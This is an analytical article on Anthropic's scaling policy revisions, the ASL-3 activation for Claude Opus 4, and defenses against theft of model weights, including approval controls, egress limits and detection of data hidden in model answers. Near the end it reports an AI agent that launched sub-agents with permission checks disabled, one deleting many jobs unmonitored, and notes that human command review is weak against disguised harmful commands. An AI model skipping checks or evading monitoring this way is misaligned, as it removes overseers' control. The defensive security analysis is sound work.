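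The demotion matters most for the secrecy of training methods. The 2023 policy made it a separate commitment, but the 2024 revision mentioned it only in half a sentence of the plans, and Anthropic did not list the change in its changelog.

### Criticism of the rewrite

The sharpest criticism of the move away from specific controls came from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. In remarks quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a staff member argued that Anthropic had replaced precise definitions with vague descriptions, and that the public now had to accept a "trust us to handle it appropriately" approach. He had expected the policy to become more specific as the technology advanced and the company gained experience. He also worried that more room for judgment would lead Anthropic to put growth ahead of safety as competition increased.

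An item-by-item reply in the same discussion agreed that the new policy was vaguer overall and that its threshold for AI research was much higher than the old one for autonomy. But it answered "no" to whether the Security Standard had become weaker, since both versions were quite vague. It also argued that the first policy had not been as precise as SaferAI suggested, and that even its autonomy tasks were partly placeholders.

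Commenters on Anthropic's announcement were concerned about who would make the decisions. One wrote that test results had once triggered the company's if-then rule, but that the trigger was now the judgment of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, the new Responsible Scaling Officer. Amodei had a strong financial incentive to release models. Another commenter objected that the 2023 policy had not fixed its tests in advance either, and that the two men would be approving or rejecting a case that staff had already made. The critic conceded both points but still thought the new trigger was less objective. An outsider can at least understand a pass mark of 50%, and version 2.0 had no equivalent.

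One commenter changed sides during the debate over security. After comparing the old and new texts, the commenter first objected that the new standard was "more vague and meta" and would fail the "LeCun test", which asks whether a policy would still be good enough if a company that did not take the risks seriously adopted it. The test is named after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who dismisses many of those risks. Another participant answered that the new version was much more specific about what Anthropic had to defend against and how it had to check its defenses, and that these were the most important parts. The critic then agreed, on the grounds that nobody yet knew which protections would work best and that a company that committed itself to particular ones would waste resources.

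Anthropic's later experience supports this argument. One of the main controls it announced in May 2025, a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, is in neither the 2023 list nor the plans of October 2024, so a fixed list would not have required it. A company working from a list may also be tempted to tick off items whether or not the result is secure. If it has to keep out a corporate espionage team, it must look for whatever weakness such a team would use.

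Promising an outcome is only useful if someone can tell whether the company has achieved it, and "highly protected" has no agreed measure. The commenter who changed sides therefore added that such strong commitments need external auditing. Stein-Perlman made a similar point about the policy as a whole, arguing that flexible measures make the approval procedure very important and that this one was little more than a decision by two company officers.

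An Anthropic employee replied that no outside organization could yet carry out such an audit. Someone from METR, the testing group, disagreed, saying that METR had limited capacity but that the bigger obstacle was how much access the companies were willing to give. The employee's argument is even weaker for security. Few people in 2024 knew how to audit tests for dangerous abilities, but firms that check companies' defenses against intruders had existed for decades, and Anthropic already relied on outside validation such as SOC 2 for its ASL-2 security. It could therefore have promised to publish an outside opinion on whether it met the ASL-3 standard.

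### What version 2.1 changed

In March 2025, Anthropic split the AI research threshold in two and added a second weapons threshold. The wording of the ASL-3 Security Standard stayed the same.

| Ability | Security under version 2.0 | Security under version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain and use weapons of mass destruction | ASL-3 | ASL-3 (CBRN-3) |
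| Substantially help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states | No threshold | ASL-4 expected (CBRN-4) |
| Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | At least ASL-3, with protection against states expected | ASL-3 (AI R&D-4) |
| Dramatically accelerate AI progress | At least ASL-3, with protection against states expected | At least ASL-4 (AI R&D-5) |
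| Software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours | Aim to be at or near ASL-3 | Aim to be at or near ASL-3 |

The new weapons threshold, CBRN-4, gave Anthropic a description to test models against, which its argument about states had lacked. A model would reach the threshold if it could help a team with the skills of new biology PhDs to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. If a model fell short, Anthropic could now say with some justification that theft by a state would add little to the danger from biological weapons.

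Anthropic raised the security requirement for models that dramatically accelerate AI research from at least ASL-3, under version 2.0, to at least ASL-4. It defined dramatic acceleration as two years of average progress within a single year, or roughly a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute. Anthropic roughly estimated that between 2018 and 2024, computing power for the largest models had grown 4.2-fold per year, better algorithms had contributed a factor of 2.8, and improvements after training another factor of 3. Together these multiply to about 35 per year, or roughly 1,000 over two years (35 × 35).

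Stein-Perlman had already criticized this definition because effective compute is hard to measure and a company that waits until it has observed a 1,000-fold increase will by then be moving even faster. Anthropic's wording partly deals with this, since a projected increase also counts.

For a model that can replace an entry-level researcher, the split lowered the security that Anthropic had led readers to expect, but it broke no binding commitment. The firm minimum was ASL-3 both before and after. In version 2.0, however, Anthropic had written that it expected to require a higher standard, one that would protect against theft by states, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration". The word "especially" implies that it expected this for models that can replace a researcher as well, and its announcement of that version had described the security requirement for AI research as "potentially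 ASL-4 or higher". Version 2.1 turned the expectation into a requirement for dramatic acceleration and dropped it for models that can only replace an entry-level researcher.

In return, the public got a firm commitment at this level to a written case about models pursuing unintended goals, which Anthropic had previously only expected to require. But this doesn't protect the weights from theft. The usual reason for leaving out state attackers, that their weapons programs already have experts, fits poorly here because a state trying to catch up in AI could gain a great deal from thousands of copies of a competent junior researcher.

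Anthropic had recognized this danger in 2023, when it guessed that ASL-4 would cover any model whose weights would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program". It may have decided by 2025 that a model able to do an entry-level researcher's work wouldn't be that large a boost, but if so, it didn't explain why. The changelog mentions the split and the "additional detail" on safeguards, but gives no reason for choosing ASL-3.

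The stronger standard, ASL-4 security, also remained almost undefined. Anthropic described it only as protection against theft by states and promised more information later. In version 2.1, Anthropic also dropped its 2023 rule of preparing tests one level ahead, arguing that dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels. Instead, it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, and describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. Anthropic kept these thresholds unchanged in version 2.2, the policy in force when it released Claude Opus 4.

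## Why was the standard activated in May 2025, and what did Anthropic show for it?

Anthropic activated the standard because its tests could not rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic training make biological weapons. The company described many security measures but published few figures and no test results for them, so readers mostly have to trust its account of how well the model's weights were protected.

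### The decision to prepare early

Anthropic's previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, stayed under ASL-2, but the decision was harder than earlier ones. One internal team tested the model for dangerous abilities and a second team criticized the findings. They repeated this over several rounds because the first results were hard to interpret. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* concluded that the model was far enough below the thresholds for ASL-3. It also reported a "substantial probability" that Anthropic's next model would need ASL-3, partly because people using Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done somewhat better at tasks that stood in for weapons work.

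After that release, Anthropic decided to put its next most advanced model under ASL-3 even if tests had not shown that this was necessary. Anthropic said it wanted the protections ready before they were required, and that it expected to find faults that would take time to fix. Starting early also made a forced pause in training less likely.

Anthropic called the activation of ASL-3 for Opus 4 precautionary. That fairly describes the early preparation, which the policy did not require. But after the tests, Anthropic had little choice under the policy, because it could not show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold. It could have avoided ASL-3 only with better evidence that Opus 4 was safe without it, and it reserved the right to return to ASL-2 if it found such evidence later.

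Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, called the launch the policy's "first real test".

### What the weapons tests found

On most of Anthropic's tests, a low score shows that a model lacks an ability it would need to be dangerous, but a high score doesn't establish that the model is dangerous. Showing that a model has crossed a threshold is harder and usually takes a trial with human participants. A model was therefore likely to reach ASL-3 the way Opus 4 did, by scoring too high for Anthropic to rule out the risk.

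The main trial measured how much Claude helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to write a plan. Some groups had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two Claude 4 models, the control group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much.

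| Test | Anthropic's limits | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to the control group | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant additional risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| First virology task, with five attempts | Below 0.5 rules out ASL-3; above 0.8 indicates it | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Second virology task, with five attempts | Same | 0.72 | 0.635 |
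| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Designing DNA that works and evades safety screening | Success with at least one pathogen | None | None |

Opus 4 was within the limit on the planning trial, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out ASL-3, which was a sensible reading of a small trial. Both averages had a margin of 13 percentage points, and if the control group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been above 2.8. However, every participant's plan contained critical failures, and Anthropic considers written plans a much weaker test than real laboratory work.

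The strongest evidence for ASL-3 came from the first virology task, where Opus 4 exceeded the score Anthropic had set as a sign that a model needs the standard. Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the model for three days and found that it substantially increased risk in parts of the process but made errors that would have stopped many attackers. On the knowledge questions, however, Opus 4 did slightly worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Because the results were mixed, "could not rule out" is an accurate summary.

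The evidence for leaving Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 was less clear than the decision suggests. Both of Sonnet 4's virology scores fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rule called for further evaluation, and the planning trial used an earlier and probably weaker version of the model. Anthropic relied on the evidence as a whole, including Deloitte's finding that Sonnet 4 performed much like its predecessor. Some of the new security probably protected Sonnet 4's weights too, because a thief could use the same staff laptops and company networks to reach either Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.

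### The other route to ASL-3 security

Version 2.2 of the policy also kept the checkpoint for models that can do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks. Anthropic aimed to be at or near ASL-3 security by the time its models reached that checkpoint. Around then, it would publish an update on its progress and start testing for the two AI research thresholds.

Anthropic measured the checkpoint with two tests, and they disagreed:

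- **Fixing real software bugs.** The models tried 42 problems that would each take an engineer more than an hour. The pass mark was 50%. Opus 4 solved 16.6 on average, or about 40%, and Sonnet 4 solved 15.4.
- **Removing near-duplicate lines from a large file.** This is a single task, published by METR, and a model passed if at least 20% of its attempts were good enough. Opus 4 managed 15 of 46, or 33%, and Sonnet 4 managed 8 of 29, or 28%.

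In the system card, Anthropic reported these results without stating whether either model had reached the checkpoint. It decided that the second test had become so easy that it could no longer rule anything out. The remaining test, on bug fixing, suggests that neither model had reached the checkpoint, because a model that fails most problems that take an hour or more is unlikely to be reliable on a wide range of longer ones. But two tests are limited evidence about a wide range of tasks.

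The uncertainty had little practical effect, because the checkpoint only required Anthropic to aim for ASL-3 security, which the company was introducing anyway. The binding threshold was AI R&D-4, the ability to do all the work of a junior remote researcher. The evidence on this was clearer. Opus 4 scored 0.355 on a set of research tasks where any score below 0.6 ruled the ability out, and none of the four Anthropic researchers who tried the model thought it could replace a junior colleague. Anthropic called this threshold "ASL-4 autonomy" in the system card, although under its policy a model that reached it would need only ASL-3 security.

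The CBRN-3 threshold was therefore the only reason the policy required ASL-3 security for Opus 4.

### How Anthropic approved the safeguards

Before the launch, Anthropic had to decide which standard the model needed and whether the company had met it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on both questions.

For the first decision, the team that tested the model wrote a Capability Report, and a separate internal team reviewed it. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4 during training and gave the decision-makers every version's scores, so they could see if an earlier version had scored higher than the final one.

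For the second decision, version 2.2 set out the following steps:

1. Staff write a Safeguards Report for each required standard. It documents the measures, argues that they are sufficient and recommends whether to deploy the model.
2. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has met the standard.
3. They share the decision, the report and any feedback with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.
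4. The company reviews and re-approves the safeguards at least once a year.

If the argument in the report isn't good enough, Anthropic must restrict deployment and further training.

The procedure also calls for feedback from internal and external experts, mainly to improve Anthropic's methods for next time. On "high-stakes issues", Anthropic wrote only that the two officers would "likely" ask for this feedback before deciding. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, three months before the first annual review was due, so the review was never tested under these rules.

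The Safeguards Report on security is an internal document. Anthropic's public account of security is a section of about eight pages in the activation report. Anthropic covered deployment more fully in a separate public report, which interpreted the vague requirement to be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse as two more concrete ones: identifying the most likely ways that AI could help someone make such weapons, and putting significant obstacles in their path. Anthropic published no similar interpretation of "highly protected", the key phrase in the Security Standard.

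In the activation report, Anthropic wrote that it believed its measures met the deployment requirement, and quoted the wording of the standard. In the security part, it described how it was implementing the standard and matched its measures to the criteria, but did not explicitly state that it was now highly protected against most attackers. The approval procedure implies that the two officers had reached that conclusion.

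Anthropic also didn't report when each security control took effect. It activated the standard as part of the launch, but the weights had existed for some time before then. The controls may already have been running during the final months of training, or some may have started only in May, leaving the weights with weaker protection until then.

### The attacks it prepared for

Anthropic's threat model started with the attackers that the policy places in scope, from hacktivists to corporate spies. It replaced the policy's "internal employees" with "basic insiders", in line with a footnote that Anthropic had amended eight days earlier. It excluded "nation-state attackers" and groups at the level of an advanced persistent threat (APT), meaning skilled, well-funded intruders who stay hidden in a network for a long time. Version 2.2 of the policy is more precise because it excludes only about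 ten non-state groups, while "APT-level" doesn't limit the number.

The company then identified six main ways to attack:

1. **Staff devices:** infecting a laptop or phone, stealing passwords with fake emails, or taking the device itself.
2. **The supply chain:** tampering with software libraries or development tools that Anthropic uses, or attacking its cloud providers.
3. **Physical attacks:** breaking into an office to steal devices or plant surveillance equipment, or coercing employees.
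4. **Cloud systems:** exploiting servers that face the internet or services with the wrong settings.
5. **Privilege escalation:** turning limited access into access to sensitive data.
6. **Exfiltration:** getting the data out, over the network, through a compromised device or through an outside service.

A theft normally combines several of these methods. A criminal group might trick an engineer into giving up a password, use that account to take over a more powerful one, and copy the weights to its own servers. Attackers use the first four methods to get in, the fifth to get closer to the weights, and the sixth to take them out. Defenders can stop the theft at any of these stages, so a control can be useful even if it isn't perfect.

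The list does not cover distillation, the copying of a model through its answers, because Anthropic focused on the files that contain the weights. Someone who distilled the model would still have a partial copy of its abilities.

Anthropic's staff developed the threat model, then asked outside partners whether it was complete. The company also ran simulated attacks to find controls it had overlooked. It did not name the partners or report any findings from the simulated attacks.

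### The new controls

Anthropic wrote in the activation report that it had introduced "more than 100 new controls", but in the announcement it described "more than 100 different security controls", which could include older ones. The company didn't publish a list, and the report names only about 30 measures. The total means little because companies may divide the same measures into different numbers of controls.

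Anthropic singled out four improvements. The two that protect the model weights most directly are requiring a second person's approval for access to the weights and limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The other two protect staff computers and the company's code.

Staff computers now run only approved programs. Anthropic listed this as an aim in 2023 and now calls it binary allowlisting (a binary is a program file). Separate software monitors these computers for suspicious behavior.

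Anthropic claimed only that this combination blocks "less sophisticated malware". That is realistic, because a skilled attacker can often misuse a program that is already on the list. But the standard also covers organized cybercrime and corporate espionage teams. Some of these are skilled, so Anthropic has to rely on the controls that apply after the first break-in to stop them.

Anthropic reprinted the Security Standard in an appendix and described it as quoted in full from version 2.2, but the reprint uses "binary allowlisting" where the policy uses "binary authorization". Binary authorization is the broader term and can also mean checking that servers run only approved software. The change makes the requirement look closer to what Anthropic had done, but it had no practical consequence, because the policy listed the item only as something Anthropic expected to include, and the company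 also reported signature checks on its software builds.

The fourth improvement is tighter control over changes to the code that protects the weights. An attacker who could alter this code unnoticed might disable a control or add a backdoor. Anthropic now requires a cryptographic signature on every change to the relevant repositories and extra reviews for some changes. It has also made particular teams responsible for the most critical parts. A signature shows whose key approved a change but not whether the change is harmless, so the reviews have to catch harmful changes from an employee whose account or judgment has been compromised.

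Claude does some of this reviewing. Anthropic uses it to speed up checks of routine changes, "especially for less sensitive files", and repeat reviews of small updates to work that someone has already approved. The word "especially" doesn't limit Claude to less sensitive files, and Anthropic did not specify which changes always need a human reviewer.

### The evidence for each criterion

The table sorts what Anthropic reported by the kind of evidence it gave. An "assertion" states that a measure exists but gives outsiders no way to check it.

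| Criterion | Measures reported | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modeling | Lists of attackers, assets and attack methods; outside consultation; simulated attacks | Assertion, apart from the published lists |
| Perimeters and access controls | Divided networks, encryption, hardware security keys, access by job role, office security, approval by a second person | Assertion |
| Lifecycle security | Vetted hardware suppliers, allowlisting, scans of outside software, signed builds, reviewed code changes | Assertion |
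| Monitoring | Central logs, automatic alerts, intrusion detection, honeypots | Assertion |
| Resourcing | 5.2% of employees in security and security-adjacent roles | Number |
| Existing guidance | SOC 2 Type 2, CSA STAR Level 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001; use of NIST 800-53 and SSDF | Certificates for the first four, assertion for the others |
| Audits | Outside audits of the early control design; penetration tests; bug bounty | Audits without published results |
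| Third-party environments | Partners "must implement equivalent security controls" | Assertion |

Anthropic said it kept most of this short because it lacked space and security professionals already knew the methods. It may also have wanted to avoid helping attackers, which is a good reason to withhold the details of a network but a weaker reason to withhold an auditor's overall conclusion.

The reported share of staff doing security work, 5.2%, is just above the low end of the policy's target of "roughly 5-10%". If an outside reviewer decided that one in twenty of the people counted did not do security work, the share would fall to 4.9%, which would probably still meet the target because of the word "roughly".

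The share also appears to have fallen from the figure of around 8% that Anthropic gave a year earlier, though the two figures may count different roles. If they are comparable, the security team still grew as long as Anthropic's total headcount rose by more than about 54% over the year.

The certificates are the only evidence that comes from a named outside process. For SOC 2 Type 2, an independent auditor checks whether a company's controls worked over a period of time, usually several months. ISO 27001 covers how an organization manages information security, ISO 42001 covers how it manages AI, and CSA STAR Level 2 covers cloud services.

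These certifications show that Anthropic ran an orderly security program, but not that it could stop a corporate espionage team from stealing the weights, because thousands of companies with less valuable files meet the same general standards. Anthropic had already named SOC 2 as a suitable check for ASL-2, so holding it doesn't show that Anthropic met the higher ASL-3 standard.

This part of the report omits the most relevant guidance, RAND's study of how to protect model weights. Anthropic did not explain which of RAND's recommendations it had adopted or which of the five security levels it had reached.

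Outside auditors examined Anthropic's initial design for the ASL-3 controls and made "important suggestions" for improving it. This is a good sign, since the company asked for criticism while it could still change its plans. But a design audit can assess only whether the controls would work if staff carried them out properly, not whether staff did so.

The policy also expected an audit of that second kind, based on a sample of working controls. Anthropic wrote that it would keep having outsiders review how effective its measures were. It did not report a finished audit of the whole ASL-3 program, though the policy required only plans for one. Anthropic also mentioned regular penetration tests and a bug bounty, which a commenter had noticed was missing in 2023.

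Anthropic covered outside environments in a single table entry. It listed the measures partners must have, including multi-factor authentication, protection against insiders and code review by more than one person, but did not say whether it had checked that partners had them.

### What was still unfinished

Anthropic expected that its first version would "almost certainly not be perfect" and listed the remaining work, most importantly "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". An exception is permission not to follow a rule. For example, someone whose old tool stops working under allowlisting might be allowed to run unapproved software. A bypass is a way around a control, whether deliberate or accidental.

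Every large company has some of these exceptions, so having them doesn't mean that Anthropic had failed the standard. The risk depends on how many there were and where. Fifty exceptions on computers that cannot reach the weights might be harmless, while one on a system that stores the weights could undo several other controls. Anthropic didn't say how many it had. It also planned to make its metrics for resolving exceptions on time more visible, which suggests that its managers did not yet have as clear a view as they wanted.

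Anthropic also wanted to remove risks sooner after they appeared, automate more of its checks, and bring in outside experts more often. In the announcement, it said it would keep improving its limits on outgoing data, which it called preliminary, and its defenses against more sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic later wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that implementing ASL-3 "did prove feasible" and that it had been improving the safeguards ever since. That answers one question from 2023, whether a company could introduce such a standard and still release competitive models. It is harder to tell from what Anthropic published whether the weights were highly protected on 22 May 2025.

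## How do two-party control and limits on outgoing data protect the weights?

Two-party control makes it harder for a thief to reach the weights, and a limit on outgoing data makes it harder to transfer them out. Anthropic has explained how both work, but it has not published how carefully its staff check each other's requests or how low the data limit is, the two facts that matter most for judging these protections.

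### How an employee gets access to the weights

In its activation report, Anthropic described an automated system that takes an employee through four steps:

1. The employee logs in with a physical security key, a small device that connects to a computer.
2. The employee gives a reason for needing the weights.
3. A second person approves the request at the time the employee makes it.
4. The permission runs out by itself after a limited period.

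The security key keeps out anyone who has stolen only a password. It proves its owner's identity by answering a mathematical challenge, and the secret it uses never leaves the device. Anthropic's keys also work only with particular web domains, so an employee who falls for a fake login page gives the attacker nothing usable.

The approver can check the reason given for a request. For example, if an engineer asks for the weights to fix a fault on her team's servers, a colleague can confirm that the fault exists. The request also leaves a record that investigators can later compare with what she did.

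Many companies approve access in advance by putting people on a list when their job requires it. These lists go out of date as people change jobs, and an attacker who takes over a listed account gets its access immediately. If every request needs a new approval, a stolen account alone is usually not enough to gain access.

Time limits on access leave fewer accounts for an attacker to use and for security staff to watch. Suppose 50 engineers each need the weights for four hours a week. An attacker could use any of the 50 accounts at any moment if access were permanent, but if permissions expire after each session, only about one account has access at a given time on average (50 × 4 hours, divided by the 168 hours in a week). Anthropic similarly wrote that the control reduces how much it has to monitor.

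The time limit doesn't help if the intruder is already in the account when a legitimate permission begins. Short sessions reduce this risk. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that users of cloud accounts with special privileges must log in again every hour, and that only devices it has approved can log in to systems containing weights.

Little of this was new in May 2025. In its July 2023 post, Anthropic had compared two-party control to a vault that two people must open with two keys, and noted that major technology companies already used it widely. The plans Anthropic published in October 2024 included the security key, the justification, the colleague's approval and keeping each permission as narrow as possible.

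The activation report lists two-party control among the improvements made for ASL-3 but later refers to Anthropic's "continued use" of it, so at least part of the system must have already existed. Anthropic may have automated the system or extended it to more of its other systems, but didn't explain what had changed.

### How much a second approval is worth

Two-party control mainly defends against a single failure, such as one stolen account or one employee acting alone. Its value depends on how often the second person catches a bad request.

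As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 1% chance that an attacker takes over the account of someone who can request the weights. If the approver wrongly approves 5% of the attacker's requests, the chance that the attacker gets access is 1% × 5% = 0.05%, or one in 2,000. That is 20 times less likely than without a second approval. If the approver approves 90% of such requests, the chance is 1% × 90% = 0.9%, barely lower than the 1% chance with no approver.

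This calculation assumes that the attacker controls only one of the two accounts, but a single campaign of fake emails might reach a whole team. Suppose that whenever the attacker controls the requester's account, there is a 20% chance that they also control the approver's. Even with a careful approver, the overall risk then rises to 0.24%, almost five times as high as before. Anthropic's security keys are therefore important for approvers as well as requesters.

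Anthropic's descriptions of two-party control don't include how often colleagues refuse requests, or results from tests in which someone submitted a false request to see whether a colleague would notice. Outsiders would learn more from either than from knowing that the control exists, and publishing this information wouldn't obviously help a thief.

Anthropic does have evidence that its staff become careless in a similar situation. Its employees use Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs on a user's computer. It usually asks for approval before running a type of command the user hasn't already allowed. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that users' reviews of these commands seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant to the task. It suspected that users had stopped being cautious because almost every command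 they saw was harmless. Most users also let the tool make code changes and run simple commands without asking.

People presumably see requests for access to weights less often, and they know what is at stake. But most of these requests will also be legitimate. Someone who approves five a week for two years will have seen about 500, perhaps none of them malicious, and may by then be approving them out of habit. The 5% in the example could therefore be realistic in the first month but too optimistic a year later.

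The best remedy is fewer requests. Researchers who work through managed interfaces, as Anthropic has wanted since 2023, rarely need the weights themselves, so the remaining requests stand out. In February 2026, Anthropic was still considering a pilot in which all interaction with its models, including internal research and training, would go through such interfaces. The pilot was one of several candidate projects, and the company chose two others, according to its *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its former safety goals. Some internal work presumably still involved handling the weights directly.

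### Where two-party control does not help

Two employees who agree to steal the weights can approve each other's requests. Two-party control still discourages this, because a dishonest employee has to find a willing partner, anyone they approach might report them, and the log records both names. Requiring a third approver would make collusion harder, but would also slow down honest work.

The choice of approver also matters, because a junior employee may find it hard to refuse a manager. Anthropic refers only to "a second party" in the activation report and to "a second employee" in later ones. It doesn't say whether the approver must belong to another team or whether a manager can ask a subordinate.

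Two-party control may protect against more than the standard requires. Eight days before activation, Anthropic removed employees who can request this kind of access from the list of attackers its security must withstand. Two-party control still restrains these employees, and it also protects against an outsider who has taken over one of their accounts.

Two-party control covers access by people, but programs also use the weights. Every server that runs Claude has to read them, and nobody can approve each response. Anyone who can change the software on those servers might therefore reach the weights indirectly. Anthropic's October 2024 plans addressed this by combining two-party control with mandatory review of production code.

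AI agents, which carry out tasks on an employee's behalf, make the distinction between people and software harder to maintain. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started more agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover these agents, and staff found out only because of the deletion.

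Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake, and has since added controls that would very likely have blocked it from skipping the checks. Nobody stole anything, and the case did not involve a request for weights. But a colleague who approves a person's access judges that person's reasons, and may not know which agents will use the same access.

### Why the size of the weights helps the defender

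A limit on outgoing data, called an egress bandwidth control, doesn't depend on identifying the thief. The same limit applies whether a criminal with a stolen account or a pair of dishonest employees tries to copy the weights over the network.

Limits on outgoing data work because the weights of a large model take up far more space than most of the data a company needs to send out. A 500-word chatbot answer is about three kilobytes. One terabyte, a plausible size for a large model, is equivalent to more than 300 million such answers. A limit can therefore delay a thief for days without users ever noticing it.

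The time it takes to steal a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection. A terabyte is eight trillion bits, so sending one at ten billion bits (10 gigabits) a second takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. The table uses invented sizes because Anthropic has said only that its weights are "multi-terabyte".

| Limit on outgoing data | 100 gigabytes | 1 terabyte | 3 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
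| 10 gigabits a second | 80 seconds | 13 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 2 hours | 22 hours | 3 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 22 hours | 9 days | 28 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 9 days | 93 days | 278 days |

Limiting outgoing data slows a theft, but security staff still have to stop it. Suppose they need four days to notice unusual traffic, work out what it is and cut it off. At 10 gigabits a second, the thief would have the whole one-terabyte file before anyone read the first alert. At 10 megabits a second, the thief would have less than half of it after four days, and such an incomplete set of weights would be of little use.

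The limit can also partly make up for weak detection. If defenders have a 1% chance of noticing the theft on any given day, their chance of catching it is about 9% over nine days and about 61% over 93 days. If they have a 20% chance each day, their chance of catching even the nine-day theft is about 87%.

The two controls protect the weights better together than either does alone, because a thief must get past both. In the example with the careless approver, an attacker had a 0.9% chance of getting access. If the attacker then has a 39% chance of spending 93 days copying the file unnoticed, the risk of a complete theft falls to about 0.35%. This calculation assumes that the two controls fail independently, but a fault in the monitoring system, for example, could hide both a suspicious request and the traffic that followed.

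### What Anthropic claimed in May 2025

Anthropic presented two-party control as an established practice and the limits on outgoing data as "more unique" to protecting model weights. In the activation report, it also called the limits experimental. Anthropic's security systems can block outgoing traffic that looks unusual.

Anthropic called the limits on outgoing data "preliminary" and wrote that "over time" it expected to make them low enough that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult. This implies that they were not yet that low when it activated the standard, so a thief who had already broken into the right systems might still have been able to take the weights before anyone noticed.

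Anthropic could still have met the standard, because the policy did not mention limits on outgoing data and other controls might have stopped the thief earlier. But the limits are meant for cases where those controls have failed, and at launch Anthropic did not claim that the limits were strong enough to stop a theft at that point.

Anthropic said the work on limits had already brought a second benefit by making theft easier to recognize, even where a limit is still too high to slow it down much. Before staff can set a limit, they have to find out which data leaves the protected systems, where it goes and why, so they learn what normal traffic looks like. A nightly backup, for example, may send far more data than a fault report.

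### Where the limits on outgoing data fall short

A company can't set the limit below the amount of data it has to send. If it delivers a billion answers a day, at three kilobytes each, a limit on its total traffic would have to allow at least three terabytes a day, which is enough to send out a one-terabyte model in eight hours. The company can set much lower limits for individual parts of its network, but every part that serves users still needs some outgoing traffic.

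Anthropic sometimes has to move the weights, because it also offers its main models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and copies must reach computers that those companies run. At 10 megabits a second, a three-terabyte model would take four weeks to transfer. Presumably Anthropic allows faster transfers in such cases, and these need strict protection of their own.

Compression also weakens the protection from limits on outgoing data. If someone can shrink a file to a quarter of its size, a theft that would have taken nine days takes a little over two. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) concludes that compression makes theft more feasible. The defenses it considers include limiting outgoing data, making weights harder to compress, and adding watermarks to trace stolen copies.

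With the same limit on outgoing data, a thief could copy out a smaller model sooner. This could become a bigger problem, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from fewer weights. Anthropic already requires ASL-3 protection for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which it describes as less capable than Claude Opus 4.6, though it doesn't publish the size of either model. If a model a tenth the size can have the same dangerous ability, Anthropic will need a limit ten times lower to give its security staff the same amount of time to respond.

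Bandwidth limits barely protect small secrets. A password or a description of a training method is tiny compared with a model, so an attacker could send it out almost instantly at any speed that allows normal work. Anthropic therefore needs other measures to keep training methods secret, as it promised in 2023.

A network limit applies only to traffic that passes through it, so it doesn't stop someone from carrying away a storage device or sending data over an unmonitored connection opened by mistake. To reduce the risk of such mistakes, Anthropic automatically tests changes to its infrastructure where appropriate, checking, for example, that two machines that should not exchange data still can't. It also uses its cloud providers' controls to prevent anyone from saving weights to storage outside its security perimeter.

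### Checking what leaves, as well as how much

Since companies have to let answers out, researchers have looked for ways to detect data hidden in them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a separate server that checks whether the model could plausibly have produced each answer from the text it received. Someone who hides data in the answers has to alter them, and the server looks for signs of this.

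With this check, a theft that would have taken two days takes more than a year, and users can still get as many answers as before. The company can also hold back an answer that fails the check and have the model generate a new one.

The result is encouraging, but it covers only data hidden in a model's answers. According to the proposal, the method cannot protect the weights on its own. It would not stop a thief who copies the files through another connection, so a company would still need ordinary limits on the rest of its traffic.

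A company that checks billions of answers will sometimes get false alarms by chance. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate, run on 1,000 honest batches of answers, will raise ten on average. Staff who repeatedly investigate innocent cases may start to ignore the warnings, just as approvers may stop reading requests.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) proposes a statistical test that adds up evidence of exfiltration from one answer to the next. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, however long the system runs. A company can therefore check the result after every answer instead of waiting for a fixed number of them.

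In tests on four models, the method quickly caught every simulated leak by attackers who knew less about how the system generated its answers. It was less reliable against better-informed attackers, and missed some very slow leaks within the 250 answers it examined. Leaks that slow might not matter much for a file as large as a model's weights, but they could still reveal a small secret. The paper concludes that checking answers can reduce this kind of leak but never eliminate it, because a server that answers questions must send something out.

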